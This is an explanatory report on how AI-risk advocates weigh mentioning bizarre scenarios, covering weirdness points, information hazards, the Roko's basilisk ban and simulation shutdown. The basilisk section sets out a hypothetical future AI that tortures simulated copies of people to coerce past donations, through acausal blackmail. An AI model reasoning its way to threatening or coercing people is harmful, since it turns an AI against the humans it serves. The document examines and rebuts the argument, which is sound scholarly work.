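# Whether to mention strange AI risk scenarios to the public and policymakers

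## What information hazards and weirdness points are

People who warn about the dangers of artificial intelligence have to decide how much to tell the public and policymakers about what they think is possible. In this report, a strange scenario is a possible outcome that most listeners would find bizarre, whatever its probability. Examples are that our world may be a computer simulation, or that an AI might kill every human being and keep scans of their brains to trade with aliens. Mentioning a strange scenario can make the speaker less credible, and in a few cases people have feared that it would harm the listener. Leaving it out can mislead the listener about what the speaker expects.

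In May 2024, Gretta Duleba, communications manager at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explained in *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (2024) how the institute would talk to policymakers and the public. MIRI is a Californian nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of the most advanced AI. It planned to say that AI that is smarter than humans and has the wrong aims will kill everyone. A reader objected that some of MIRI's own leading figures thought an AI might preserve a few human minds. Duleba replied that a long document might have room to mention a scenario in which aliens buy brain scans. But she did not expect the scenario to reassure anybody, and going into detail about it "doesn't feel like a useful way to spend weirdness points".

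"Weirdness points" is an informal name for the supposed limit on how many strange claims a speaker can make before people stop taking the speaker seriously. The phrase comes from the online communities around effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how money and careers can do the most good. A philosopher had already described the same worry more generally, as one kind of information hazard.

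### Harm from true information

In *Information Hazards*, Nick Bostrom (2011) defined an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and so causes harm or enables someone to cause it. He left out false information because the ways it harms people are mostly obvious. He aimed to catalogue these hazards and provide a vocabulary for discussing them, and did not try to weigh their harms against the benefits of knowledge.

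Many people use "information hazard" more narrowly than Bostrom did, to mean knowledge that hurts the person who has it. An explainer written for Convergence Analysis, a group that studies threats to humanity's survival, corrects this. Bostrom's term covers both the spoiled ending of a film, which harms only the person who hears it, and the design of a weapon, which mostly harms people who never see the design. The explainer also recommends the weaker phrase "potential information hazard" when nobody can name a specific way the information would cause harm, because otherwise the label would apply to all of biology.

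Bostrom's definition covers only true information, which makes it hard to apply to strange scenarios, since most of them are conjectures. If someone loses sleep over a scenario that could never happen, the harm came from a falsehood, and the definition does not strictly apply. It can still be true that a scenario is possible, or that a respectable argument for it exists. Anyone who calls a strange scenario an information hazard is committed to at least one of those two claims.

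Bostrom first sorted the hazards into six types by how the information travels. Data hazards, such as the published genome of a lethal pathogen, and template hazards, such as the influence of a bad role model, have little to do with strange scenarios. The other four types come up when people argue about what to tell the public.

An idea hazard is an idea that can be dangerous to spread even without technical detail. Bostrom's example is the idea of using nuclear fission to make a bomb. A well-prepared developer can work out the rest from that idea, and just learning that someone else has succeeded makes a second attempt more likely. If a strange scenario's content is dangerous, it will usually be an idea hazard, since strange scenarios rarely include technical instructions.

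An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to an idea that is already public. Anyone who wants to do harm has to search among an enormous number of possible methods. Bostrom observed that if defenders talk mainly about viral attacks, they tell an attacker that viruses are promising. The fact that an idea is already on the internet therefore lowers the stakes of repeating it, but does not settle whether to do so.

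An evocation hazard comes from how something is described. A vivid account of an event can set off psychological processes that a dry account of the same event would not. For example, a line in a risk table about the mistreatment of copied minds and a short story told from inside one of those minds may describe the same possibility, but the story could give a reader nightmares. Writers can often reduce this hazard by changing the style without leaving out any information.

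A signaling hazard arises when people draw conclusions about a speaker from the speaker's choice of topic, apart from what the speaker says about it. Bostrom wrote that some topics attract crackpots, so serious academics avoid them for fear that an interest in them "signals intellectual flakiness". This is the credibility problem that Duleba was weighing, described without the metaphor of points.

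Bostrom argued that this harms both individual thinkers and society. Thinkers suffer undeserved damage to their reputations merely for working where crackpots also work. Society suffers because the most able researchers and their sponsors protect themselves by choosing respectable subjects, which leaves an important question without good answers. Some researchers stay but use needless formalism or elaborate apparatus that a crackpot would find hard to imitate, which he considered a less effective way to study the subject. The process probably reinforces itself, since each careful researcher who leaves raises the share of crackpots and gives the next one more reason to leave. Speakers who consider only the damage a strange claim could do to their own reputation will overlook the harm to society, as will those who keep quiet to protect the field's reputation.

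Fear of embarrassment can keep experts quiet even on ordinary topics. Bostrom cites a study of the US Federal Reserve committee that sets interest rates. After the committee began publishing detailed transcripts of its meetings, members voiced less dissent, and the quality of debate seemed to fall. The finding concerns dissent in general, so it doesn't show how much worse a strange claim would fare.

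Even so, Bostrom did not recommend secrecy as a rule. He warned that clumsy attempts to suppress a discussion often backfire, because an adversary who notices the concealment infers that the idea is valuable, and because secrets are alluring in themselves. His example is *Spycatcher*, the memoir of the former British intelligence officer Peter Wright. Bostrom thought the book rather dull, but it became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it. Suppression backfires in this way only if someone notices it. A ban is public, whereas a speaker who quietly leaves out a scenario runs little risk of this kind until a critic points out the omission.

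He thought that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to carry on as if it did not exist. In others it is to choose a suitable format or to supply more information, because partial knowledge is sometimes more dangerous than fuller knowledge. He also noted that restrictions on information have often served the people who imposed them. He closed by suggesting that the strongest argument for an uncompromising norm of truthfulness may itself be an information hazard, the risk that the norm will decay once people allow themselves convenient exceptions.

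### A budget for strange claims

Bostrom described the danger of looking like a crank but did not advise readers on how to manage it. Three years later, Peter Wildeford (2014) gave such advice in *You have a set amount of "Weirdness Points". Spend them wisely*, published on the Effective Altruism Forum under his earlier name, Peter Hurford. He had heard people mention weirdness points many times but could not find a post explaining the concept, so he wrote one.

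Wildeford's reasoning starts from familiar findings about how people judge. People are less likely to believe an idea if it sounds absurd, even when the evidence is overwhelming, or if few others believe it. And through the halo effect, in which one trait affects how people see the whole person, one odd opinion makes the rest of someone's opinions look odd. Wildeford pointed out that the halo effect also works the other way, so someone who is conventional in most respects can make a single unconventional belief look more reasonable. This is why he pictured weirdness points as a currency in short supply. If you ask your friends to give half their income to MIRI, become vegans, have their bodies frozen after death and campaign for open borders, they will resist. He hypothesised that you would do much better by pushing only one of these.

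He advised advocates to rank their causes and use their weirdness points on the most valuable, even if that means keeping silent about another very important one. They should dress conventionally, so as not to use up points on clothes. Where a less startling policy would do nearly as much good, they should argue for that one. For example, they could propose a better tax credit for low earners and looser zoning laws instead of a universal basic income. He also suggested two sales techniques, starting with a small request and building up, or starting with a huge one and settling for less.

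One recommendation was that effective altruists might loosen the cluster of beliefs that the public associated with them. For example, they could leave AI risk to MIRI, so that 80,000 Hours, the movement's career-advice charity, would say little about it. In 2014, then, a prudent advocate might have limited any talk of AI risk. Ten years later, Duleba took that subject for granted and limited talk of aliens instead.

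Wildeford opened the post by saying that he did not think the evidence for the idea was all that strong and that he was sceptical himself. He ended it by asking for a literature review and for market research into how weird people actually found each belief. When readers criticised the post, he said it applied only to people doing advocacy and accepted that one can earn points as well as spend them. In 2022 he wrote that readers had taken it more seriously than he wanted. He thought the movement had needed to look normal in 2014 but now had enough standing to be somewhat weird. He had also come to see weirdness as an asset, because it had drawn attention to neglected subjects such as AI risk. He was unsure whether the post had done more good than harm.

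One reader objected to the words "set amount", replying that nobody has a fixed number of points. A speaker can always say one more odd thing and will get a little less attention for it, which is sometimes worthwhile. On this view, a speaker considering whether to spend a minute on brain scans in front of a legislator only has to ask whether that minute is worth the lost attention, whereas a fixed number of points would force the speaker to drop some other unusual claim. Katja Grace's essay *The economy of weirdness* works through several other models, including one in which a strange opinion makes some people like the speaker more and others less.

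Another reader objected that "weird" lumps together several judgements. Listeners may decide that a speaker is unprofessional, is unrealistic about politics, or forms beliefs in an untrustworthy way. Wearing a suit helps only with the first. The third matters most for someone describing an AI that trades with aliens. The reader added that, by their own standards of evidence, listeners are probably right to trust someone less for holding many radical views. Wildeford agreed that this analysis was better than his own.

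The presentation of a strange idea may matter as well as its content. *Spend Writing Weirdness Points Well*, an essay on the writer Gwern Branwen's website, applies to prose the economist Robin Hanson's advice that contrarians should conform in most things and choose carefully where to dissent. It argues that the stranger the idea, the more conventional the presentation should be. The essay compares Bostrom with Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, who has written about many of the same possibilities. Bostrom wrote in academic form and from Oxford, while Yudkowsky used parables and fiction, and only Yudkowsky became the target of satirical plays and videos. The comparison is suggestive at best, since the two men differ in much besides style, and the essay concedes that readers may simply dislike marginal theories. But it fits with what Bostrom called evocation, and it points to the option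 of mentioning strange scenarios in a dry style instead of leaving them out.

### Idiosyncrasy credits

Soon after Wildeford's post appeared, a commenter told him that social psychologists already called the idea "idiosyncrasy credit", and he added a note saying so. The term goes back to Edwin Hollander's 1958 article in *Psychological Review*, *Conformity, Status, and Idiosyncrasy Credit*. Students of social psychology were taught that a group's leader keeps to its norms, perhaps more tenaciously than anyone else, but also that leaders are free to change those norms. Hollander wanted to explain how both could be true.

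He reconciled the two observations by considering how a member's standing changes over time. A group forms an impression of each member, and the favourable part of that impression accumulates like a balance in an account. Members add to the balance by being competent at the group's task and meeting its expectations, and they draw it down by deviating. Members with a large balance can do things for which the group would punish a newcomer, so the leader conformed first and deviated later.

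Unlike Wildeford's original points, Hollander's credits are earned, so a person's supply isn't fixed. They also count only with a particular group. An AI researcher may have built up a great deal of credit among colleagues over ten years but have none in a legislator's office, where nobody has seen the researcher be right about anything. Fame can partly make up for this. In his replies, Wildeford mentioned the astronomer Martin Rees and the technology investor Jaan Tallinn as people whose visible achievements let them be openly odd, while the typical effective altruist had no such protection.

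### The objection from personal harm

Emery Cooper argued in a long comment on Wildeford's post that the notion of weirdness points can itself hurt people. Cooper was objecting less to the post than to the slogan it had become. Cooper had always been fairly weird, partly for reasons outside anyone's control, and had feared rejection because of it. On joining the effective altruism movement, Cooper took some comfort in thinking that being liked had nothing to do with the goals that mattered. The idea of weirdness points removed that comfort. If an odd member damages the movement, and the movement saves lives, then every odd act makes the world worse. Cooper did not endorse this reasoning but found it hard to shake off, and became less confident and afraid to do anything at all.

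The idea of a fixed allowance makes this worse. It implies that people with a neurological difference or an unusual appearance have used up most of their points before they speak, so they must work harder on their image than others do, even though many of them find that work more tiring. Cooper also suspected that people who try hard to seem less odd often end up seeming odder. Most people already worry about rejection, and treating that worry as a moral duty adds stress with little benefit.

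Cooper allowed that the concept has some merit for people who go into policy or other very public work. The objection is therefore strong against teaching the idea to every member of a movement, but much weaker against a communications manager using it to decide what belongs in a briefing. One can also set aside the idea of personal allowances and consider the downsides of making a particular claim to a particular audience.

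### Strange is not the same as unlikely

People arguing about what to leave out often confuse how probable a scenario is with how odd it sounds. A fair coin landing heads twenty times in a row is a one-in-a-million event, but nobody would call a speaker a crank for describing it. An odd-sounding scenario can also seem fairly probable. In the discussion under Duleba's post, one participant who sided with her put only about half of their probability on an AI keeping no human brain-states for the long term, which leaves a substantial chance of the bizarre alternative, that it keeps some.

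How odd an idea seems also depends on the audience, and it changes faster than the facts. One of Wildeford's readers found that defending open borders among students carried almost no social penalty, while defending cryonics among Christian friends was out of the question. Wildeford's 2014 post used universal basic income as an example of a weird policy. The policy was no sounder two years later, but in an April 2016 survey that another reader cited, 58 per cent of Europeans had some familiarity with the idea and 64 per cent said they would vote for it.

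Three ideas recur in the stranger scenarios about AI, and each of them sounds odder than the reasoning behind it.

Bostrom's simulation argument, published in 2003, is that at least one of three things is true: nearly all civilisations die out before they can run detailed simulations of their ancestors, nearly all that can run them choose not to, or people like us are almost certainly living in a simulation. Suppose that one civilisation in a hundred runs a million of these simulations, each with as many people as a real history. Simulated people would then outnumber unsimulated ones by ten thousand to one, so someone who cannot tell which kind they are should think they are almost certainly simulated. The argument does not establish that we are simulated, because one of the first two possibilities may be true instead.

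Acausal trade is cooperation between agents who cannot communicate. Each predicts what the other would do and acts on that prediction, so both can gain. For instance, an AI might spare humanity because it predicts that some civilisation it will never meet rewards such conduct. A participant in the MIRI discussion called this a generalisation of the ordinary attitude that I will not cheat you because you would not have cheated me and I lose little by not cheating you.

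An s-risk, or suffering risk, is a risk of suffering on a far larger scale than any so far. One version involves vast numbers of digital minds in conditions nobody would choose. The evocation hazard is clearest with s-risks, because a speaker can hardly explain why the outcome is so bad without leading the listener to picture it.

A speaker who omits a scenario as "far-fetched" may believe it is improbable, or may only expect the audience to think it sounds mad. Believing that a scenario is improbable does not always justify leaving it out. As Bostrom noted, very unlikely risks to humanity's survival can deserve attention because so much is at stake.

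People who leave a strange scenario out therefore do so for one or more of four distinct reasons:

1. It could harm the hearer. This is an information hazard of the kind that the hearer suffers personally, and it remains a reason even when the hearer trusts the speaker completely and asks to know more.
2. It costs credibility. This reason weakens with an audience that already knows the idea or has grounds to trust the speaker, and it says nothing about whether the scenario is true.
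3. It would not change the hearer's decision. A legislator might back the same law whether an AI would kill everyone or nearly everyone. The speaker is predicting someone else's priorities here, and could find out by asking.
4. The speaker does not believe it. This depends only on the speaker's own estimate, and no feature of the audience can strengthen or weaken it.

Duleba's short reply drew on all of these except harm to the hearer. She argued that the scenario of aliens and brain scans would reassure nobody, so it would not change what policymakers ought to do, and that describing it would use up credibility. She also wrote that a different suggestion, that future systems might keep humans physically alive, did not seem plausible to her. A critic who thinks it quite likely that many humans would survive can therefore accept everything she said about weirdness points and still dispute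 that judgment.

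## The ban on discussing Roko's basilisk

In July 2010, a member called Roko wrote a post on LessWrong, a community blog about reasoning and AI founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky. He argued that a future AI might punish anyone who had known about threats to humanity's survival but had not given all their spare income to reducing them. The post started a dispute over whether a strange scenario could harm the people who read about it, since reading the post would put them in danger if Roko was right. Yudkowsky deleted the post and its comments and banned the subject from the site for about five years.

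Another member compared the idea to "BLIT", a 1988 science-fiction story by David Langford about an image that destroys the minds of people who look at it. Langford called the image a basilisk, after the legendary reptile with a deadly glance, and the argument has been known as Roko's basilisk ever since.

### How the threat would work

Roko was writing about an AI with good intentions. Yudkowsky had proposed that a superintelligent AI should pursue what humanity would want on fuller reflection, a goal he called coherent extrapolated volition. Such an AI would do so much good that it would want to have been built as early as possible. It could not go back and speed up its own creation, but people in 2010 could try to predict how it would behave. If they expected it to punish those who knew the stakes and held back, some would give more. Roko suggested that the AI might therefore commit itself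 to punishing those who held back.

Roko thought that the AI would single out people who knew the idea. A threat cannot influence someone who has never thought of it, so the AI would gain nothing by punishing anyone else. People who had followed the argument had a rough mental model of the AI, and the threat could influence people in the past only through such models. In most retellings, the AI tortures a simulated copy of the victim, so the victim need not be alive.

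The oddest step in the argument goes from a future agent's conduct to a present decision. It comes from a puzzle called the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. They get $10 each if both cooperate and $1 each if both defect, but if only one defects, that player gets $15 and the other gets nothing. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does. Under causal decision theory, the most popular theory among specialists, an agent should consider only what its own act will cause, so it should defect. But suppose the other player is an exact copy of you. You will both make the same choice, so the only possible results are $10 each or $1 each, and cooperating looks right.

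Yudkowsky had devised an alternative called timeless decision theory, which gives this second answer. It applies even when the players live centuries apart, provided each knows enough about how the other reasons. Acausal trade relies on the same kind of reasoning. Roko replaced the promise in such a trade with a threat.

Roko concluded that nobody should build an AI with the goal Yudkowsky had proposed, not that people should donate. A commenter replied that threats of torture would bring a mob with pitchforks to Yudkowsky's institute (now MIRI) sooner than they would bring donors, and Roko answered that he was on the mob's side.

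### Why the argument fails

Most of the LessWrong members who commented rejected the argument. Once the AI exists, nothing can make it exist sooner, so torturing people for what they failed to do would use up resources for no gain. This objection is enough to reject the argument for anyone who accepts causal decision theory.

Yudkowsky could not dismiss the threat on the grounds that the AI would gain nothing by carrying it out, because his own decision theory allows for agents that keep a commitment after it stops benefiting them. In a Reddit discussion in August 2014, he further objected that the AI would do best if people believed the threat and it then never carried it out. It therefore has a reason to be sincere only if its targets can tell a sincere AI from a bluffing one, which would require very detailed knowledge of how it reasons. Two AI systems that understood each other well and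 badly wanted to cooperate might manage this, but Yudkowsky wrote that nobody on Earth, himself included, knew enough to make themselves vulnerable to this kind of blackmail even if they tried.

People can also refuse to give in to threats. A blackmailer who correctly predicts that someone will never give in gains nothing by threatening them. Yudkowsky had recommended accepting acausal bargains that benefit both sides and ignoring acausal blackmail in his first reply to Roko. But one LessWrong member who worked on these problems admitted that he did not know how to formally distinguish blackmail from other bargaining. Another asked what would happen if the blackmailer had committed itself to punishing even people who would never give in.

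Nobody has settled these questions, and *Roko's basilisk may work on humans*, a later LessWrong post, argues that the usual reasons for thinking people are immune are inconclusive. That is a fair criticism of anyone who claims to have proved immunity, but it gives Roko's argument little support. He would still need to explain how a person could know a future AI's reasoning well enough for the threat to work.

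The argument also has a weakness that does not depend on decision theory. *Explaining Roko's Basilisk* (2020), a post on Freethought Blogs, calls it a transhumanist version of Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. The usual reply to Pascal is that other gods might punish the belief. Similarly, for every AI that would torture people for not helping it, one can imagine another that would torture them for helping.

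### Yudkowsky's reply and the ban

Yudkowsky replied furiously in July 2010. He called Roko an idiot and told him, in capital letters, that thinking in detail about superintelligences that might blackmail you was the only thing that could give them a motive to blackmail you. He said he was removing the post because it could give people horrible nightmares and give distant superintelligences a motive to carry out the blackmail. He added that he doubted anyone foolish enough to think about the subject knew enough detail to be at risk. Roko soon deleted his account and his other contributions, and later wrote that he wished he had never come across the ideas.

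In December 2010 Yudkowsky was still deleting comments about the post. In *Best career models for doing research?*, a LessWrong discussion of academic careers, one member wrote that they had wondered why nobody answered their comment on the subject, then viewed the site while logged out and found that the comment had vanished for everyone else. The member had suspected that the comment might cross a line and had asked in it to be told if it needed editing. Someone else called it "kinda creepy" that people did not know when they had been censored. Another member warned that the censorship made the whole of AI safety look like a joke and would make it harder to win over scholars outside Yudkowsky's circle.

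Yudkowsky gave his fullest explanation on Reddit in 2014. He said he had been shocked that someone would think he had found an idea that would get its readers tortured, and then post it straight onto the public internet. He said it had never occurred to him that Roko's version was right, but it seemed close to many similar ideas, one of which might work and none of which could benefit a reader. He admitted that he had been foolish to shout and should have made clear that he did not believe the argument.

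Some readers doubted this account, and the 2010 reply leaves room for doubt. In it, Yudkowsky refers to "a genuinely dangerous thought" and never plainly says that Roko was wrong. But he also remarks that nobody was likely to know enough to be in danger, which fits what he said later.

The ban ended in October 2015, when a member who had helped explain the affair on the site announced that people could discuss the basilisk again, although moderators might still delete poor discussions. According to Wikipedia's article *Roko's basilisk*, Yudkowsky said that year that he regretted his initial overreaction.

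### Distress and a working variant

The two harms that Yudkowsky named call for different responses. An argument can frighten people even if it is wrong, and the obvious way to reassure them is to explain clearly why it fails. But if some variant might work, explaining the flaw in the current version could show someone what to repair. Yudkowsky gave this reason for his reluctance when he described the main obstacle in 2014, and he kept other obstacles to himself. A ban meant to prevent the discovery of a working variant therefore withheld reassurance from anyone who was already afraid. A MetaFilter post, *posting such things on an Internet forum could cause incalculable harm* (2014), quotes an account in which Yudkowsky thinks that the basilisk would not work but will not explain why.

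The second harm would be an information hazard in Bostrom's sense only if a working variant of the basilisk existed, and nobody is known to have found one. Yudkowsky wrote in 2014 of "potential information hazards".

The evidence of distress is thin. The earliest comes from Roko's post, where he wrote that one person at Yudkowsky's institute had been so worried by the possibility of punishment that they had terrible nightmares. Since the nightmares came before the post, reading it cannot have caused them. Yudkowsky quoted the sentence in his reply, and some readers later mistook the words for his own.

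The story grew as people repeated it. The *Observer* reported a rumour that a reader had suffered a nervous breakdown. In *Slate*, David Auerbach wrote that, according to Yudkowsky, Roko had given several users nightmares and brought them to the point of breakdown. Yudkowsky's reply mentions nightmares but no breakdowns. For a time Wikipedia stated that Yudkowsky had reported breakdowns among readers. A former Wikipedia administrator checked the three sources cited and found that none of them supported the claim. The MetaFilter post repeats a broader claim, that some people familiar with LessWrong's ideas had suffered serious psychological distress.

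The idea plausibly troubled a few susceptible people, but the available reports do not support the picture of a community in panic. One long-standing member remembered reports of severe reactions at the time, and another recalled a man who was "hideously upset" and prone to anxiety and obsession. There is also the later case of Ziz LaSota, who leads a group known as the Zizians. According to Wikipedia's article, LaSota believes that the basilisk is real, and the idea heavily influenced the group's philosophy. LaSota held many other unusual beliefs, so it is hard to say how much this one mattered.

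### The case for the ban in 2010

Yudkowsky's strongest argument was that readers had nothing to gain. If an idea cannot help the person who hears it and has even a small chance of doing harm, spreading it is inconsiderate, and nobody needs to work out the chance first. Roko's decision to publish looked worse because he believed the danger might be real. Yudkowsky saw himself as being like the people in Langford's story who try to remove a deadly image that vandals spray on walls.

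The theory behind the argument was also new. Few people had studied how agents that reason in this way might threaten one another, so it was too early to be confident that no version of the argument could work. A researcher who had been working on these problems in Oxford recognised garbled versions of his own ideas in Roko's post, and wrote that the information probably did most readers more harm than good. At first the ban also seemed to do little harm, because it covered one subject on one website and people could discuss that subject anywhere else. The researcher offered to bet $500 against $50 that LessWrong would ban no other topic in the next 20 months, leaving aside things like spam and threats. Yudkowsky later said he had had no idea that the affair would grow as it did.

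The claim that readers had nothing to gain is disputable, though. Roko was warning about a design for a very powerful AI, and its designers would want to know if a well-meaning AI might torture people as an incentive. A member who opposed the ban argued that suppressing the idea made it slightly more likely that someone would overlook the problem when it mattered. Roko could probably have made the point without telling readers that they were now in danger, but that was a reason to ask him to rewrite the post, not to ban the whole subject.

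### How the story spread

A few months after the deletion, an anonymous editor added the affair to the article about LessWrong on RationalWiki, a site devoted to debunking pseudoscience. The editor inferred from Yudkowsky's reply that LessWrong's members believed the argument. Since they could not discuss it on LessWrong, RationalWiki remained the main source on it for several years. Its later article, *Roko's basilisk*, grants that Roko did not originate the underlying ideas, but holds that LessWrong advocates almost all of the argument's premises.

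Retellings also reversed the argument's purpose. RationalWiki described it as a way of persuading people to adopt certain beliefs about AI or even to donate money, and *Business Insider* told readers they had better help the robots. Nobody seems to have produced an example of anyone using it to raise money. The error mattered to Yudkowsky's reputation because using a bad argument to extort money is much worse than running a website where someone posts one.

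Auerbach's article, "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time", appeared in *Slate* in July 2014. He accepted that Yudkowsky might not believe in the basilisk, but took the ban as a sign that Yudkowsky considered the idea dangerous. He also wrote that at least some members held all the beliefs the threat required, and that he worried less about the basilisk than about people who thought they had risen above conventional morality. He had moved from judging an argument to judging the people associated with it, which is how Bostrom's signaling hazard causes harm.

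Later in 2014 the webcomic *xkcd* published a strip about the AI-box experiment, in which one person plays an AI and tries to talk another into releasing it. The strip also mentioned the basilisk, and its hidden caption made fun of people who took the idea seriously. In the LessWrong thread *xkcd on the AI box experiment*, one member regretted that many readers would learn about a serious AI safety problem alongside a speculation they were meant to laugh at.

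Yudkowsky responded to the comic with a long Reddit comment attacking RationalWiki, which the comic had not mentioned. Several members thought he was making matters worse. One suggested a short, amused apology. Another suggested saying plainly that he had overreacted, that it was reasonable to remove something that made people anxious, and that there was serious work on decision theory behind the thought experiment. Another member complained in the same thread that Yudkowsky had removed several people without warning from LessWrong's Facebook group after they joined discussions of the *Slate* article. Yudkowsky replied that he had been removing everyone who made stupid comments, not just people who mocked the basilisk.

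By then the story was circulating outside LessWrong. The Conversation's *Elon Musk, Grimes, and the philosophical thought experiment that brought them together* recounts how Musk thought of a pun on "Rococo" and Roko's basilisk, then found that the musician Grimes had already used it in a music video. By 2020, according to *Explaining Roko's Basilisk*, the idea was basically a meme for mocking LessWrong or tech enthusiasts in general, even though it was unclear how seriously anyone on LessWrong had taken it.

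Critics were still using the basilisk against Yudkowsky in 2026. That July, the West Coast Stat Views post *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference* (2026) quoted an attack by Carl Brown, who comments on technology as Internet of Bugs. Brown pointed out that the basilisk came from the website of Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book warning about superintelligent AI. Brown also mentioned the ban and repeated *Slate*'s claim about breakdowns. He acknowledged that some people who fear AI reject every version of the argument, but thought it still showed the godlike powers they attribute to AI. The blogger compared the basilisk to a vengeful God casting people into hell and called its believers flaky.

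### Whether the idea or the ban did the damage

Bostrom had warned that clumsy suppression can make an idea more attractive. This is now known as the Streisand effect, and the basilisk has become a standard example. Even the Oxford researcher who thought the information harmful concluded in 2010 that the deletion was a mistake, because it had led more people to read about the idea. He wrote that Yudkowsky recognised this too.

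The ban drew attention to the argument, gave critics their main evidence that LessWrong believed it, and prevented members from answering them on the site. Without the ban, Roko's post would have been one more odd argument that other members had rejected, and *Slate* would have had little to report. Scolding Roko publicly and keeping the ban for years were separate mistakes. Yudkowsky should not have announced the danger in capital letters on a public page if he thought someone might repair the argument, and he had no good reason to keep the ban so long if he thought nobody could.

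This one case is weak evidence for a general rule about suppression, however, because people hear only about attempts that fail. A LessWrong member pointed out that a program on Reddit's technology forum had removed every post about the carmaker Tesla for more than a year before anyone noticed. If Yudkowsky had quietly persuaded Roko to withdraw the post, few people might know of it today.

The idea itself also hurt LessWrong's reputation. It is sinister, easy to retell and close enough to religion to embarrass a site devoted to rationality. The scholarly article *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* treats it as an example of implicit religion, and readers can understand Musk's pun without knowing about the ban. Brown's main complaint, that the story reveals an exaggerated picture of what AI could do, would still apply if Yudkowsky had left the post alone. The ban probably explains why so many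 people heard of the basilisk, but the strangeness of the idea helps explain why critics still found it useful more than ten years after the ban ended.

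## The risk that a simulation is shut down

Yudkowsky feared that Roko's argument could hurt the people who read it. If our world is a computer simulation and whoever runs it switches it off, everyone would die, including people who had never heard of the idea. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) lists this among the ways humanity could end. Bostrom ranked the sudden ones roughly by how probable he thought them, and put a simulation shutdown third, after the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology and nuclear war, and just ahead of a badly programmed superintelligence. He offered the order only as a starting point for discussion.

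Bostrom knew that some readers would find it frivolous to list simulation shutdown alongside nuclear war. He answered that people should judge such risks by reasons, not untrained intuition. Until someone refuted the argument that we may live in a simulation, he wrote, "it would be intellectually dishonest to neglect to mention simulation-shutdown". He left out supervolcanoes, gamma-ray bursts and religious doomsday scenarios, among other things, because he thought them too unlikely to end humanity.

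### Later lists for wider audiences

In 2015 the Global Challenges Foundation, which tries to make decision-makers aware of the greatest threats to humanity, published *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation* (Pamlin and Armstrong, 2015). Its list included supervolcanoes and artificial intelligence but not the shutdown of a simulation. Pamlin and Armstrong knew of the idea. When they checked which threats 19 organisations worked on, they included "simulation" as a category, and apparently none of the 19 worked on it. Armstrong was Bostrom's colleague at Oxford, and Bostrom had helped to set up the collaboration behind the report.

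Pamlin and Armstrong gave three general grounds for leaving a risk out: its impact was too limited, nothing useful could be done about it, or another item already covered it. They also listed a dozen rejected risks, with the ground for each. They rejected vacuum collapse, a hypothetical event that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path, because no countermeasure exists. Simulation is not on that list, and they gave no reason for leaving it out, though the lack of a countermeasure might seem to apply there too. They did remark that popular culture makes it harder to discuss the end of civilisation seriously, but this was a complaint about all twelve risks they included.

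The philosopher Toby Ord, who contributed to the 2015 report, published his own table of risk estimates in *The Precipice* (2020). The table has rows for unforeseen and other man-made risks but none for simulation.

Popular Science's *Oxford Institute Forecasts The Possible Doom Of Humanity* named simulation shutdown as the writer's favourite among Bostrom's disaster scenarios and asked how the hell anyone would prepare for it.

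### The simulation argument

Bostrom listed the risk because of his simulation argument, which he published in full the following year. It describes ancestor simulations, in which an advanced civilisation recreates its own history or variations on it. These simulations must be detailed enough for the people inside to be conscious, so the argument assumes that consciousness depends on what a system computes and not on what it is made of.

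In *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?* (2003), Bostrom argued that simulators need only produce what the people inside observe, and can fill in distant or microscopic details when someone looks. This would take less computing power than simulating the whole universe down to the quantum level, which he conceded nobody could do without radically new physics.

The fraction of people like us who live in simulations is then

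$$f_{sim} = \frac{f_p \, f_I \, N}{f_p \, f_I \, N + 1}$$

where $f_p$ is the fraction of civilisations that survive long enough to be able to run ancestor simulations, $f_I$ is the fraction of those that choose to, and $N$ is the average number that each of these runs. In the earlier example, where one civilisation in a hundred runs a million simulations, the product $f_p \, f_I \, N$ is 10,000. About 99.99 per cent of people like us then live in simulations, and we probably do too. Because a mature civilisation could run so many, the result stays close to one unless $f_p$ or $f_I$ is almost zero. At least one of three things must therefore be true, and each has a different consequence for shutdown:

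1. Almost all civilisations die out before they can run ancestor simulations. We then probably have no shutdown to fear, but we should expect something else to destroy us.
2. Almost all civilisations that could run them do not. We probably live in an unsimulated world, and neither danger follows.
3. We almost certainly live in a simulation, and the simulators could end it at any time.

According to the philosopher Preston Greene, Bostrom recommended dividing one's confidence among these three possibilities, which would make the chance that we live in a simulation about one in three. Bostrom (2025), in *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, gives no number, saying only that the probability is substantial. The philosopher David Chalmers puts it at at least 25 per cent. Scientific American's *Do We Live in a Simulation?* reported an analysis that found the odds roughly even, but found that they would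 shift overwhelmingly in favour of simulation if humans ever learned to simulate conscious beings.

None of these numbers is the probability of a shutdown, because a simulation could run for billions more years. Estimating the risk for this century requires multiplying the chance that we live in a simulation by the chance that the simulators would end it within the century, and nobody has direct evidence about their plans.

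Bostrom suggested in 2002 that the simulators might shut down our simulation because of something we do, or for reasons unconnected with us. One possible trigger is our running ancestor simulations ourselves, because the simulators' computer would have to run those too, and perhaps further simulations inside them. The simulators might then shut down our simulation just as we became able to run others. Bostrom now adds that they could instead limit how much computing we do, and that the people in a simulation would not necessarily cease to exist when it ended.

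### Greene's case against testing

In 2012 three physicists proposed looking for signs of a simulation in cosmic rays, the high-energy particles that reach Earth from space. Physicists who simulate small regions of space divide them into a grid of points. If our universe were simulated on a similar grid, the rays' energies and directions would show a pattern. Other proposals followed in 2017 and 2018. Greene (2018), in *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science*, argued that such tests might cause a shutdown.

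Greene's argument depends on why anyone would build an ancestor simulation. Researchers might want to know what would have happened if history had gone differently, for instance what would have prevented the First World War. They would have to run a huge number of simulations with slightly different starting conditions and look for trends, whereas someone who wanted to watch the war for fun would need only a few. So he thinks if we live in a simulation, it is at least as likely to be for research as for entertainment.

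Such a simulation is useful only if its inhabitants behave as unsimulated people would. If physicists proved that we live in a simulation and the news changed the course of history, the simulators could no longer use the results to study, say, the effects of world wars. They might repair the damage, but large repairs would also make the results unreliable. Programmers today generally find it simpler to stop a faulty program and start again.

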